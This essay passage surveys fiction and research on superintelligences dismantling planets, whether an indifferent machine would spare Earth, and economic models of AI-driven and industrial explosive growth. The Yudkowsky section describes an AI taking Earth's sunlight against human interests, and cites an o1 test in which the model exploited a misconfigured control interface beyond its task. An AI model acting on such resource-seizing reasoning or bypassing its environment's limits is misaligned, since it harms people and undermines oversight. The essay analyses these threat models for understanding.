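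Rudy Rucker mocked the idea of converting everything into computers in his novel *Postsingular* (2007). Self-copying machines called nants eat Mars and build a shell of computers around the Sun. An American president then backs a plan to feed them the Earth and run everyone in a simulated copy. A programmer saves the planet with code that makes the nants run backwards and put everything back. In the novel and related essays, Rucker objected that nature already computes richly, in every stream and wind-blown tree, so grinding it up to simulate it would not be worth it.

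Rucker is right about perfect copies, since a computer that tracked every atom of the Earth would probably need at least as many atoms as the Earth has. But a simulated city doesn't have to be perfect. Moravec allowed 10^18 bits for a person and their surroundings, while a human body alone has about 7 × 10^27 atoms. Rucker's objection also doesn't apply to builders who want to choose what their matter computes. The atoms in a rock change state constantly, but nobody can direct those changes to carry out a chosen computation, such as proving a theorem.

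### Accident

In Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985), nobody intends a conversion. The researcher Vergil Ulam turns his own white blood cells into tiny computers and, when his employer orders him to destroy them, injects them into himself to smuggle them out. The cells become intelligent, though at first they don't know that a world exists outside him. They rebuild his body, escape, and within weeks absorb most of the living things in North America. Many of the people they absorb continue as patterns within the colony, so Bear leaves it unclear how many have really died.

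Such replicators, if they are possible, could plausibly destroy a biosphere by accident, but they would be unlikely to build a Dyson swarm that way. Dismantling Mercury takes launchers, planned orbits and collectors that send power back to the right place. Replicators that could organise all this would have goals of some kind, so Bostrom's argument about resources would apply to them.

### Reasons to stop, stay home or wait

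The value of more computation may fall long before the matter runs out. Each further increase also takes more mass, since Wright found that a swarm's computation grows only as the fourth root of its mass. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) uses diminishing returns to explain why we see no aliens. It also points out that colonisation can't stay exponential, because each colony takes up space. Settlers who expand in all directions no faster than light can fill a volume that grows at most with the cube of time. However, Curtis and colleagues note that demand for computation on Earth has been very elastic, as people have kept finding new uses for more efficient computers.

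Diminishing returns are a good reason not to convert Jupiter, but they do less to protect the Earth. A swarm with 2.5 times the mass of Mercury can catch all the Sun's light, so builders could stop after converting a tiny part of the solar system and still leave the Earth dark.

The January 2025 essay *On Eating the Sun* goes further and treats the Sun as building material, since it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. A commenter on the essay replied that people would probably not dismantle the Sun if they stayed in power, because most would want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies. This seems right for any government that answers to its citizens, but the argument wouldn't apply to machines if people had lost power.

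Very capable minds might also lose interest in the outside world. In Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), superhuman minds called Powers usually deal with lesser beings for a few years and then fall silent, and nobody knows where they have gone. But the plot is about an exception, an ancient program that takes over whole civilisations after explorers wake it. The many Powers that have fallen silent are no protection against it.

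Stross explains that minds stay home because they would lose bandwidth with distance. Moravec had described the underlying effect in 1992. When thought speeds up and signals don't, places seem to move farther apart. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a person would wait 16 subjective years for a signal to get from the Sun to the Earth, and more than four million years for one to reach the nearest star. This delay is a good reason not to emigrate, but a weaker reason not to send a probe. It also puts the Earth at greater risk, because minds that refuse to leave home will value nearby matter more.

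They could also wait to compute until the universe is colder. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggested that advanced civilisations may be "aestivating", or sleeping through the warm part of the universe's history. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls with temperature. After more than a trillion years, the background temperature of space will have dropped from about 3 kelvins to about 10^-30 kelvins, so the same energy would erase around 10^30 times as many bits.

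Charles Bennett, Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting gains nothing, which removes the main reason to sleep. The temperature of space determines how much energy it takes to erase a bit only if a computer has to dump its waste heat there. The computer can instead transfer its unwanted bits to any physical system that is not yet fully disordered, using up one bit of that system's order for each bit it erases. The universe already has vast stores of such order, and they don't grow with time.

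Sleepers might still be harmful. As space expands, distant matter moves permanently out of reach, and *Life Versus Dark Energy* (2018) argues that any civilisation determined to use as much energy as possible would try to secure stars before they are lost. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* also considers ways to gather matter, one of which would deliver 35 percent of the reachable mass, use up the rest, and be very visible from far away.

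### What it would cost to spare the Earth

The Earth catches very little of the Sun's light. A disc with the Earth's radius r, at the Earth's distance d from the Sun, covers

(r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

of the sphere around the Sun, or one part in 2.2 billion. That makes it sound as if even a greedy machine would hardly notice the loss.

Sparing the Earth would mean giving up its material as well as some sunlight. The Earth has about half the mass of the solar system's rocky planets, and a twenty-eighth of all the heavy elements outside the Sun. By Wright's fourth-root rule, builders who wanted to use every kilogram would lose nearly 1 percent of their computation by leaving the Earth intact, about twenty million times what they would lose by leaving a gap for its sunlight. If they only wanted to build collectors, Mercury and Venus would supply more than enough material, and the loss would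 fall towards that from the sunlight alone.

A gap in the swarm might not be enough to protect the planet either. A 300-kelvin shell would be outside the Earth's orbit, and if its inner face were as warm as its outer one, it would heat the Earth from every direction. Together with sunlight, that heat would give the Earth an average temperature of about 60 °C before any greenhouse effect, compared with −18 °C today on the same basis. The builders would have to insulate the shell or shade the planet.

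Sparing the Earth would set the machines back most at the start. Nearly all the factories would be on Earth then, so leaving people their farmland and breathable air would slow down everything the machines build.

### Would an indifferent machine pay?

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, took the low price of one part in 2.2 billion and argued that it would make no difference. He was answering accelerationists who say that superintelligences will leave us alone because the solar system is so large. The argument runs as follows:

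1. At least one superintelligence will want as much energy as it can get.
2. It will not care about people.
3. Leaving the Earth in sunlight will cost it a little energy.
4. People will have nothing to sell that is worth that much to it.
5. An agent doesn't give up even a small amount for something it has no interest in.

Yudkowsky argues that the machine will take the sunlight that falls on Earth, even though it is a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. He compares the machine to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. Arnault won't send you $77, the same fraction of his fortune, just because he is rich.

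Yudkowsky defends the first premise by arguing that if an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. He also cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the answer. He argues that training a system to solve hard problems also trains it not to give up. The test is good evidence that a system can persist within a task, but wanting all the Sun's energy goes much further, and a persistent system could still have a goal it can finish.

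The premise about trade relies on the idea that a trade can benefit both sides without earning the weaker side enough to live on. Horses could still pull things after cars arrived, but their work no longer always earned enough to pay for their hay.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Yudkowsky acknowledges this when he says that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, and that we can't tell from his wealth what he wants. The argument therefore succeeds against the claim Yudkowsky chose to attack, because the size of the solar system doesn't protect anyone from a completely indifferent machine.

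A machine that cared about people even very slightly might spare Earth. Several readers pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77 in the example. Others replied that he gives to causes he has chosen, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and that humanity would be only one of countless possible causes for a superintelligence. But people would be asking to keep what they already have, which is easier to grant than a gift. One reader complained that Yudkowsky had not answered the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks superintelligences might care a little about what happens to people.

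How much a machine would have to care about people to spare the Earth depends on the share of its resources this would take. If it takes one part in 2.2 billion, a machine that gives people's survival a billionth of its total concern will spare the planet. If it takes 1 percent, a billionth is far too little, and the machine might look for an option that uses less, such as scanning and storing everyone or moving a few thousand people into a habitat. Moravec expected his superminds to remember humanity by simulating its history in detail, which would take very little of their energy and wouldn't require a living planet.

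Machines that care slightly could also care about the wrong thing. Some of Yudkowsky's readers worried about machines that keep people as pets, or that value a distorted version of human happiness and produce something worse than death. In *Accelerando*, concern for the old world fades. Around 2050 most of the biosphere is "wrapped in cotton wool and preserved for future examination", but by the 2080s Earth is being dismantled.

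Caution might help where kindness is missing. A superintelligence can't quickly be sure that no others exist, and another one might refuse to deal with a machine that destroyed its own makers. One reader compared humanity to an inherited work of art that costs a dollar a year to store and might someday find a buyer. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence might suspect it is living in a simulation run by somebody who is watching how it behaves. If sparing the Earth costs a share c of the machine's resources, and destroying it brings a probability p of losing a share L, the machine should spare the Earth when

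pL > c.

With everything at stake, the probability only has to exceed c, so even a very small suspicion is enough when c is one part in 2.2 billion. If c were 1 percent, the probability would have to be more than 1 percent.

Caution protects people less than the formula implies. Other superintelligences might think no worse of a machine for removing people than for removing rocks, and an unknown observer could just as well reward it for using the Sun efficiently. Unless the machine has reason to think one kind of observer is more likely, the two possibilities roughly cancel out. A small amount of real concern for people would protect them better, but nobody knows how to ensure that a superintelligence has it, or that it is concern for what people actually want.

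### Machines that keep people by choice

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012, enormous AIs called Minds run a civilisation's starships and habitats, where trillions of people live in comfort. The Minds don't need human workers, but they keep people around because they like them and because their makers gave them the Culture's values. In *Look to Windward* (2000), AIs built without values from their makers leave the physical universe almost at once. In *Excession* (1996), the Minds spend their spare time exploring imaginary universes but still look after their passengers.

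The Culture doesn't need to dismantle inhabited planets for living space, either. Its people mostly live on Orbitals, huge spinning hoops with land on the inside. In a 1994 essay, Banks calculated that the mass of the Earth would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with twenty times the Earth's surface area.

Musk told *The Economist* that his ideas about the impact of AI come from these books, according to The Free Press. The future Banks imagines depends on Yudkowsky's second premise being false. Banks's Minds are far more powerful than the people they live with, who cannot force them to stay kind.

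## How AI that improves AI could speed up growth

The world economy doubled in size between 2000 and 2019. If energy use grew at that pace, the 44 doublings needed to reach the Sun's total output would take more than 800 years, but in the smart-matter scenario they happen within decades. People who expect much faster growth usually point to AI systems that do the research needed to improve AI, or to machines that can do human jobs and be manufactured like other equipment.

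### Steady growth and accelerating growth

In exponential growth, the doubling time stays the same. An economy that doubles every 15 years is about a thousand times larger after 150 years and a million times larger after 300, but it never becomes infinite. In accelerating growth, the doubling time shrinks. Suppose the first doubling takes 15 years and each later one takes 80 percent as long as the one before, so the next few take 12, 9.6 and 7.7 years. If T is the first doubling time, all the doublings together take

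T + 0.8T + 0.8²T + … = T / (1 − 0.8) = 5T

or 75 years, even though there are infinitely many of them.

No real economy could follow this curve to its end. The 44th doubling would take nine hours, during which builders would have to put up collectors for the remaining half of the Sun's light. The 60th would take less time than light takes to cross the Earth's orbit. Growth has to slow down when energy, materials or time run short, so every such curve eventually flattens into an S. The early part of an S can look exactly like a climb towards infinity, so past data alone cannot show where growth will level off.

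The usual equation for accelerating growth is

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

where y is output and s is a constant. Each doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. The 80 percent example has a B of about 0.32, while a B of zero gives ordinary exponential growth.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) added random shocks to this equation and fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. He got a B of 0.55, which means that each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the last. His median date for infinite output is 2047, and he calculates a chance of about 10^-69 that the explosion never comes, which is small enough to be a good reason to distrust the model. Roodman accepts that his projection conflicts with physics, but thinks growth may still surge, most plausibly because of AI. One objection is that US output per person has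 grown by a steady 1.7 percent a year since 1820. He replies that this steadiness is harder to explain than acceleration, because standard models produce steady growth only when the modeller assumes that some input grows steadily.

Curves like this have a poor record of predicting dates. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how, in the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal extraction and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues predicted an infinite world population for Friday, 13 November 2026. That date is a few weeks away, and population growth has slowed to less than 1 percent a year. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, a curve fitted to data from 1300 to 1950 reaches infinity in the late twentieth century.

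### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson sees steps in the same history where Roodman sees a smooth curve. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled two million years of world output as three periods of exponential growth:

| Mode | Doubling time | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farmers | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 |

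Each mode grew very roughly 200 times as fast as the one before. Hanson infers that if the next jump is about as large, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In IEEE Spectrum, he started from a current doubling time of 15 years and estimated a new one of a week to a month. At two weeks per doubling, the 44 doublings would take less than two years.

Hanson had 54 estimates of world output, and the prehistoric ones are little more than informed guesses about population. Even perfect data would contain only two jumps between economic modes. He gets a third by counting the growth of animal brains before humans appeared. In an earlier mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), he fitted the curve differently and got a very different answer, with the next doubling time between one month and four years.

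Hanson tested his two models by using only data up to 1900 to predict growth in the twentieth century. The simpler model predicted 35-fold growth and the one he prefers predicted 22-fold, while actual growth was 37-fold. His preferred model also implies that the world should by now be well on its way to doubling every 6.3 years, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. His pattern is a fair reason to think that growth can jump, but very weak evidence about the size of the next jump.

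Hanson doubts that an intelligence explosion will be the cause of faster growth. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, he points out that feedback loops are easy to think up. Denser cities, for example, produce more innovation, which leads to taller buildings and still denser cities. Hardly any of these loops have ever changed the growth rate of the whole economy. His own candidate is labour that comes from factories, which ordinary growth theory can already describe.

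### Workers that factories can make

A factory can turn out a machine in days, while a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate. A simple production function shows why this matters:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. With a fixed workforce, each doubling of capital raises output by only 23 percent (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23) but doubles the cost of wear and tear. Eventually all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops unless technology improves.

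If factories can make labour too, capital and labour double together, and output also doubles. By reinvesting a constant share of its output, the economy can then grow exponentially until it runs short of materials or energy. This growth may be very fast, but its rate does not increase.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated how cheap an artificial worker would have to be. They define explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, which means a doubling time of about 2.6 years. Their model produces it if

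c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of a system that does one worker's job and s is the share of output that people invest. With Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 operations per second for a brain, the computing hardware costs about $15,000 per worker. Investing 20 percent of output is then enough, and Western countries have often invested that much. If a brain needs ten times as much computing, people would have to invest everything they produce.

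The $15,000 doesn't include a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots at about $100,000 each, and adding one per worker would raise the required investment to more than 80 percent of output. Their calculation is therefore much more convincing for office work than for mining and construction, unless robots become far cheaper or each one replaces several people.

For growth to accelerate, technology has to improve as well. Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find, with research productivity falling "in virtually every place we look" (quoted in New Savanna's *Investment and the conditions for exponential growth*, 2020). Let r be the number of times technology eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. Their results imply an r of about 0.32 for the US economy, so doubling research raises productivity by only 25 percent.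 Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Is Growth Additive?*, they find that productivity rises by constant amounts, not constant percentages, which would make its growth rate fall over time.

Yet growth can accelerate even when ideas get harder to find, provided that labour is no longer fixed. If doubling all the machines, including the artificial workers, multiplies output by 2^β, the condition is

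β + r > 1

With r at 0.32, β only has to exceed 0.68. β would be 1 if a second copy of the whole economy produced as much as the first, and lower if the copies had to share scarce land or energy.

### Objections, and tasks that stay slow

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth and judged how likely each was to prevent it. These are six of their verdicts:

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
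|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Unlikely |
| Automation spreads slowly | Unlikely |
| Developers can't make AI reliable enough to use | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely |

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. If each of the six obstacles had only an independent 10 percent chance of preventing explosive growth, there would still be a 47 percent chance that at least one would do so. They warn, however, that some of the obstacles are related, because they depend on how badly slow tasks hold back fast ones.

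The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had made that problem central to the subject in 2017. In their model, growth can stay modest even when machines do nearly everything, because essential tasks that nobody can speed up limit the total. Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for the one-off gain when AI makes most tasks almost free and people move into the rest:

gain = f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

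Here f is the share of tasks that people still have to do, and ρ is a negative number that measures how poorly one task can substitute for another. Output rises a hundredfold if f is 10 percent and ρ is −1, but only eightfold if f is 25 percent and ρ is −2.

Even the hundredfold gain would produce 30 percent growth a year only if it arrived within about 17 years, and the eightfold gain only if it arrived within eight. Erdil and Besiroglu favour the milder values of ρ based on economists' measurements of how easily machines replace workers in today's economy. Those measurements may not apply to the last few tasks in a nearly automated economy, so slow tasks look like a stronger objection than "unlikely" suggests.

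### When AI does the AI research

AI research could be among the first kinds of work to become fully automatic, since nearly all of it happens on computers. Suppose AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips. When their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and research effort doubles. That effort eventually doubles efficiency another r times, so progress accelerates if

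r > 1

Let r be the number of times AI efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does the research, efficiency grows exponentially when r is exactly 1, but when r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the feedback loop dies out. In his argument for an intelligence explosion, Good assumed that r would be high enough to produce one.

The figure of 0.32 for the whole economy would rule out an explosion by this route, but AI software may be different. On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* According to 董's Chinese report, *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, they cite central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They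 calculate that if AI took over all the research and returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

The progress behind such estimates came while researchers' computing power was growing rapidly, so some of it may be due to better hardware. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discuss evidence that better algorithms have helped mainly in very large training runs. If that continued, a company with excellent automated researchers but no new hardware would soon stop making much progress.

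Experiments also take computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. In the September paper's scenario, a company that now employs a few thousand human researchers would have millions of AI ones. Without more chips, each AI researcher would have about a thousandth as much computing for experiments as each human has now, and less after setting aside the chips needed to run the AI researchers. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments or run smaller ones, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much this would help. The world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months, which eases the shortage but makes progress depend on how fast factories can produce chips.

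Slow tasks also limit how much AI can speed up its own improvement. If two steps in training a model use equal amounts of computing and AI eliminates the computing needed for one of them, the total only halves. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the steps that AI can't yet improve hold it back.

### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its staff used early chatbots for short pieces of code, whereas later agents could edit entire files. Anthropic says its model Claude completed 26 percent of the company's AI research with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. OpenAI says its systems regularly finish research tasks that would take its staff days. Both companies are measuring themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if AI completes a large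 share of tasks, progress may not be much faster if people still do the slowest ones.

Outside tests show smaller gains. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, used a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made the training 33 times as fast over 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 percent gain cost about $2,500 in human work, then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly optimised version. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, AI agents have made only small contributions so far. The optimised starting point makes this a hard test, but real AI research also has to improve on years of earlier work.

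To estimate whether the loop can yet sustain itself, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the return to research r, the extra research effort that a more capable AI provides, and the extra capability that better algorithms provide. Progress accelerates only if the product is above 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and they estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort to reach that threshold, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

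The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude's score rose by 16 points between February 2025 and mid-2026, and Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9 percent per point, an estimate Cunningham and colleagues think is probably still too high. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

This result depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. But they also list an estimate that efficiency rises tenfold each year, which would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent. The engineers' 9 percent would then be enough for acceleration. If AI had only doubled the engineers' productivity, which is the top of the range technical workers reported in a METR survey, the gain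 would be about 4 percent per point, below both thresholds. The evidence leans against a self-sustaining loop at present, but only narrowly.

The gain per point also appears to be rising, since newer models help with more of the work. Two of the economists wrote in a July note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". Their note doesn't really contradict the September paper, which asks what would happen after full automation. That paper's 22 authors accept that the explosion might not happen. InfoCom's Greek article *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) lists their reasons as limited hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns.

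Faster AI research might also do little for the rest of the economy at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad ones that most jobs need. An AI system can practise millions of times on problems whose answers a computer can check. Running a mine or repairing a furnace offers far fewer chances to practise, and mistakes there can damage equipment. Progress could therefore accelerate only in software and mathematics for some time before machines could replace the workers who build factories.

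## How fast automated industry could copy itself

Even with better software, machines could expand physical production without people only if robots built more robots, along with the mines, power stations and chip factories that robots depend on. An industrial explosion is the acceleration in physical production that would follow when automated factories build more automated factories. Its speed depends on how long a whole industrial system takes to copy itself. Since 2025, researchers have tried to estimate that time from data on existing industries.

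### From guided workers to nanotechnology

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages: human workers directed by AI, autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology. They expect it to begin after AI has sped up its own research, and to go more slowly than that speedup. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, but it would need years to manufacture millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

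While people still do the manual work, AI systems could watch them through cameras and tell them what to do next. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers produce up to twice as much as average ones, the best-run firms produce about three times as much, and office workers who lose their jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the whole gain could arrive within a few years.

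Tenfold is probably too high. A well-run firm is productive partly because it has good workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the same improvement twice. Twice as many workers would also need more machines and materials. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reports much smaller differences between factories. A US plant that outperforms 90 percent of its industry gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of such gaps.

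Robots would take over the manual work next. Thousands of specialised machines could together produce the parts for a second set, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would at first double about once a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six years. US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they needed about two years to produce as much value as those assets were worth. Expert management by AI might at least halve that time.

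Davidson and Hadshar also imagine a $100,000 humanoid robot that works day and night at twice a person's pace. It would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But factories would have to multiply as fast as the robots, which brings the estimate back to about a year. Both calculations use today's prices and treat all output as interchangeable, although shampoo can't be used in place of machine tools to build more factories.

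Growth would then speed up as manufacturers gained experience. In most industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings each time, the robot population would go from doubling every year to doubling about every six weeks in just over five years.

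The evidence for the nanotechnology stage is much weaker. Small things generally reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit-fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest time in which machines could double their numbers. Flies have brains and can still multiply that quickly, but they depend on materials that other organisms have prepared.

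### How Binder calculates a maximum growth rate

Binder's method avoids the shampoo problem by tracking what each industry buys from the others. It has four steps:

1. Start with input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The US tables for 2017 cover about 400 industries and record, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium.
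2. Add the machines and buildings that each industry needs, and how fast they wear out. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value each year and buildings 2 to 4 percent.
3. Replace the workers. A $30,000 robot that runs around the clock does the work of about four people. By Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, $425,000 worth of data centre does the thinking of about 130.
4. Stop all consumption, reinvest everything, and find the mix of industries that grows fastest while each keeps the others supplied.

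In that mix, every industry grows at the same yearly rate g, and total output has to cover three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry, A the inputs that production uses up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the equipment needed for each unit of yearly output. John von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine, showed how to find the highest growth rate such an economy can reach.

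Suppose an economy makes only one product, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials, wears out 8 cents of equipment, and requires 80 cents' worth of equipment. The remaining 52 cents pays for new equipment, so capacity grows by 0.52 / 0.80, or 65 percent a year. With continuous reinvestment, it doubles in 0.69 / 0.65 years, or about 13 months.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives these results for US industry if factories run day and night with normal stops for maintenance. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

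| What the calculation includes | Growth rate g per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and chips | 0.79 | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption of nearly half the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The price of robots matters surprisingly little. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row rises from 11 months to 18. Giving up fossil fuels has about the same effect, since an economy that runs on solar panels and batteries at the prices expected for 2030 would double in 18 months before any delays. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, writes that an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one to double. He gives 20 months for an economy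 that reinvests half its output, presumably without the delays that the table includes.

Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, but reinvestment would remain profitable for much longer if factories could also make robot workers. Binder assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots that replace people, so the growth he describes doesn't depend on how hard new ideas are to find.

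Binder thinks existing methods could allow even faster growth if engineers chose them for speed. An economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold in the life of a machine built to last 30 years, so a cheap machine that wears out soon is a better use of steel. Factories without people would need no offices or canteens. Binder also calculates that US industry could have copied itself more than twice as fast in 1947 as in 2017, because it used more workers and less machinery for the same output. Cheap robots would make those old methods attractive again. He estimates that with changes like these, the economy would double every four to eight months.

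Delays then become a more serious limit. If equipment produces a times its own value each year, and new equipment takes τ years to install, growth satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

With a one-year delay, doubling a from 1 to 2 raises g only from 0.57 to 0.85. Builders who want faster growth would have to shorten construction times as well as improve their machines. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one or two years.

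### The years before the first doubling

The table describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries for copying itself. Construction would make up 20 percent of it, compared with 5 percent of the US economy today, and machinery 17 percent, compared with 1 percent. The United States has far too many shops and restaurants for this purpose and too few makers of machine tools.

Binder therefore expects the overall economy to take several years to double after full automation. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. In the meantime, investors would bid against one another for machinery and builders, making physical goods more expensive. Factories might hire more people for a while.

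Computer chips could slow the change further. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that chip production would be the main bottleneck because it is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. But he admitted that he had not looked at chips in detail and that his tables might hide a chip shortage within a larger industry.

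The method's weakest point is that dollar totals don't reveal dependence on a single supplier. Chip-making equipment is a small cost, but one Dutch company, ASML, makes nearly all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Like the Mercury loop, an automated economy has to make every one of its own parts, including the cheap ones.

Another reader asked who would buy all this output. According to Binder, giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production. A tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings. Custom-built mansions and other new luxuries might support a few more doublings, but ordinary consumers would not want 44 doublings' worth of goods. Growth on that scale needs another motive, such as an arms race or unlimited demand for computing power.

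### A power grid that repays its energy in ten days

With today's technology, power supply is the tightest limit on an economy that runs on sunlight. Energy payback time is how long a power system takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. If the payback time is T, an economy that relies on the system cannot grow faster than 1/T. Large solar farms now have a payback time of about a year, and Binder asked how far engineers could shorten this with plenty of robot labour and a few decades of development.

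Most of a solar panel's mass helps it survive for decades outdoors. If the power supply doubled every three months, that durability would be mostly wasted, because builders would be installing panels sixteen times as fast as a year earlier and failures among the old ones would barely reduce the supply. Binder's panel, designed to last one year, is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick that robots would unroll across the ground and staple down. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron oxide into iron and release it by letting the iron rust, would supply power at night.

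For a grid that carries electricity 1,000 kilometres, the energy needed to build each watt of average output is:

| Part of the system | Megajoules per watt |
|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 |
| Cables, converters and power lines | 0.57 |
| Storage | 0.17 |
| Total | 0.90 |

One watt delivers 0.90 megajoules in 10.4 days. Making the wiring takes nearly four times as much energy as making the panels, so moving the factories next to the solar fields would cut the energy payback time to about four days.

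The 10.4 days don't include the energy needed to build the factories that make the grid. Owners normally spread this cost over decades of output, but in an economy that doubles every two weeks, the average factory is only about three weeks old. Binder adds the factories with the equation

g × (T + Cg) = 1

where T is 10.4 days and C, which measures the energy that goes into the factories, is 154 days squared. The solution is a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in making materials and starting up new factories raise it to 16.

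Sixteen days is a bound for one industry, not a forecast for the whole economy. If Binder's design works, energy alone would not prevent growth that fast, but every other industry would have to grow as fast too. In one version of his model of US industry, making energy free shortens the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains, and he thinks they could be slower still.

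The design is also optimistic in places. Nobody has yet made its layered perovskite solar cells on a large scale, and researchers have tested its battery catalyst for hundreds of hours but not for a year. Binder assumes that, relative to the work it does, the delivery fleet takes about a nineteenth as much energy to build as today's trucking industry. His grid would also use up the known reserves of caesium before it reached 100 terawatts, although a different type of panel might not need caesium.

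Engineering studies of this kind are rare. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho complain that people argue at length about how capable AI will become but seldom estimate how hard it would be to develop a Dyson swarm or a nanotechnology factory. They suggest that researchers choose one technology, state what kind of AI they assume, and estimate how long that AI would take to develop it. They could think of only one public example, Binder's energy study. They call the comparison with fruit flies weak evidence.

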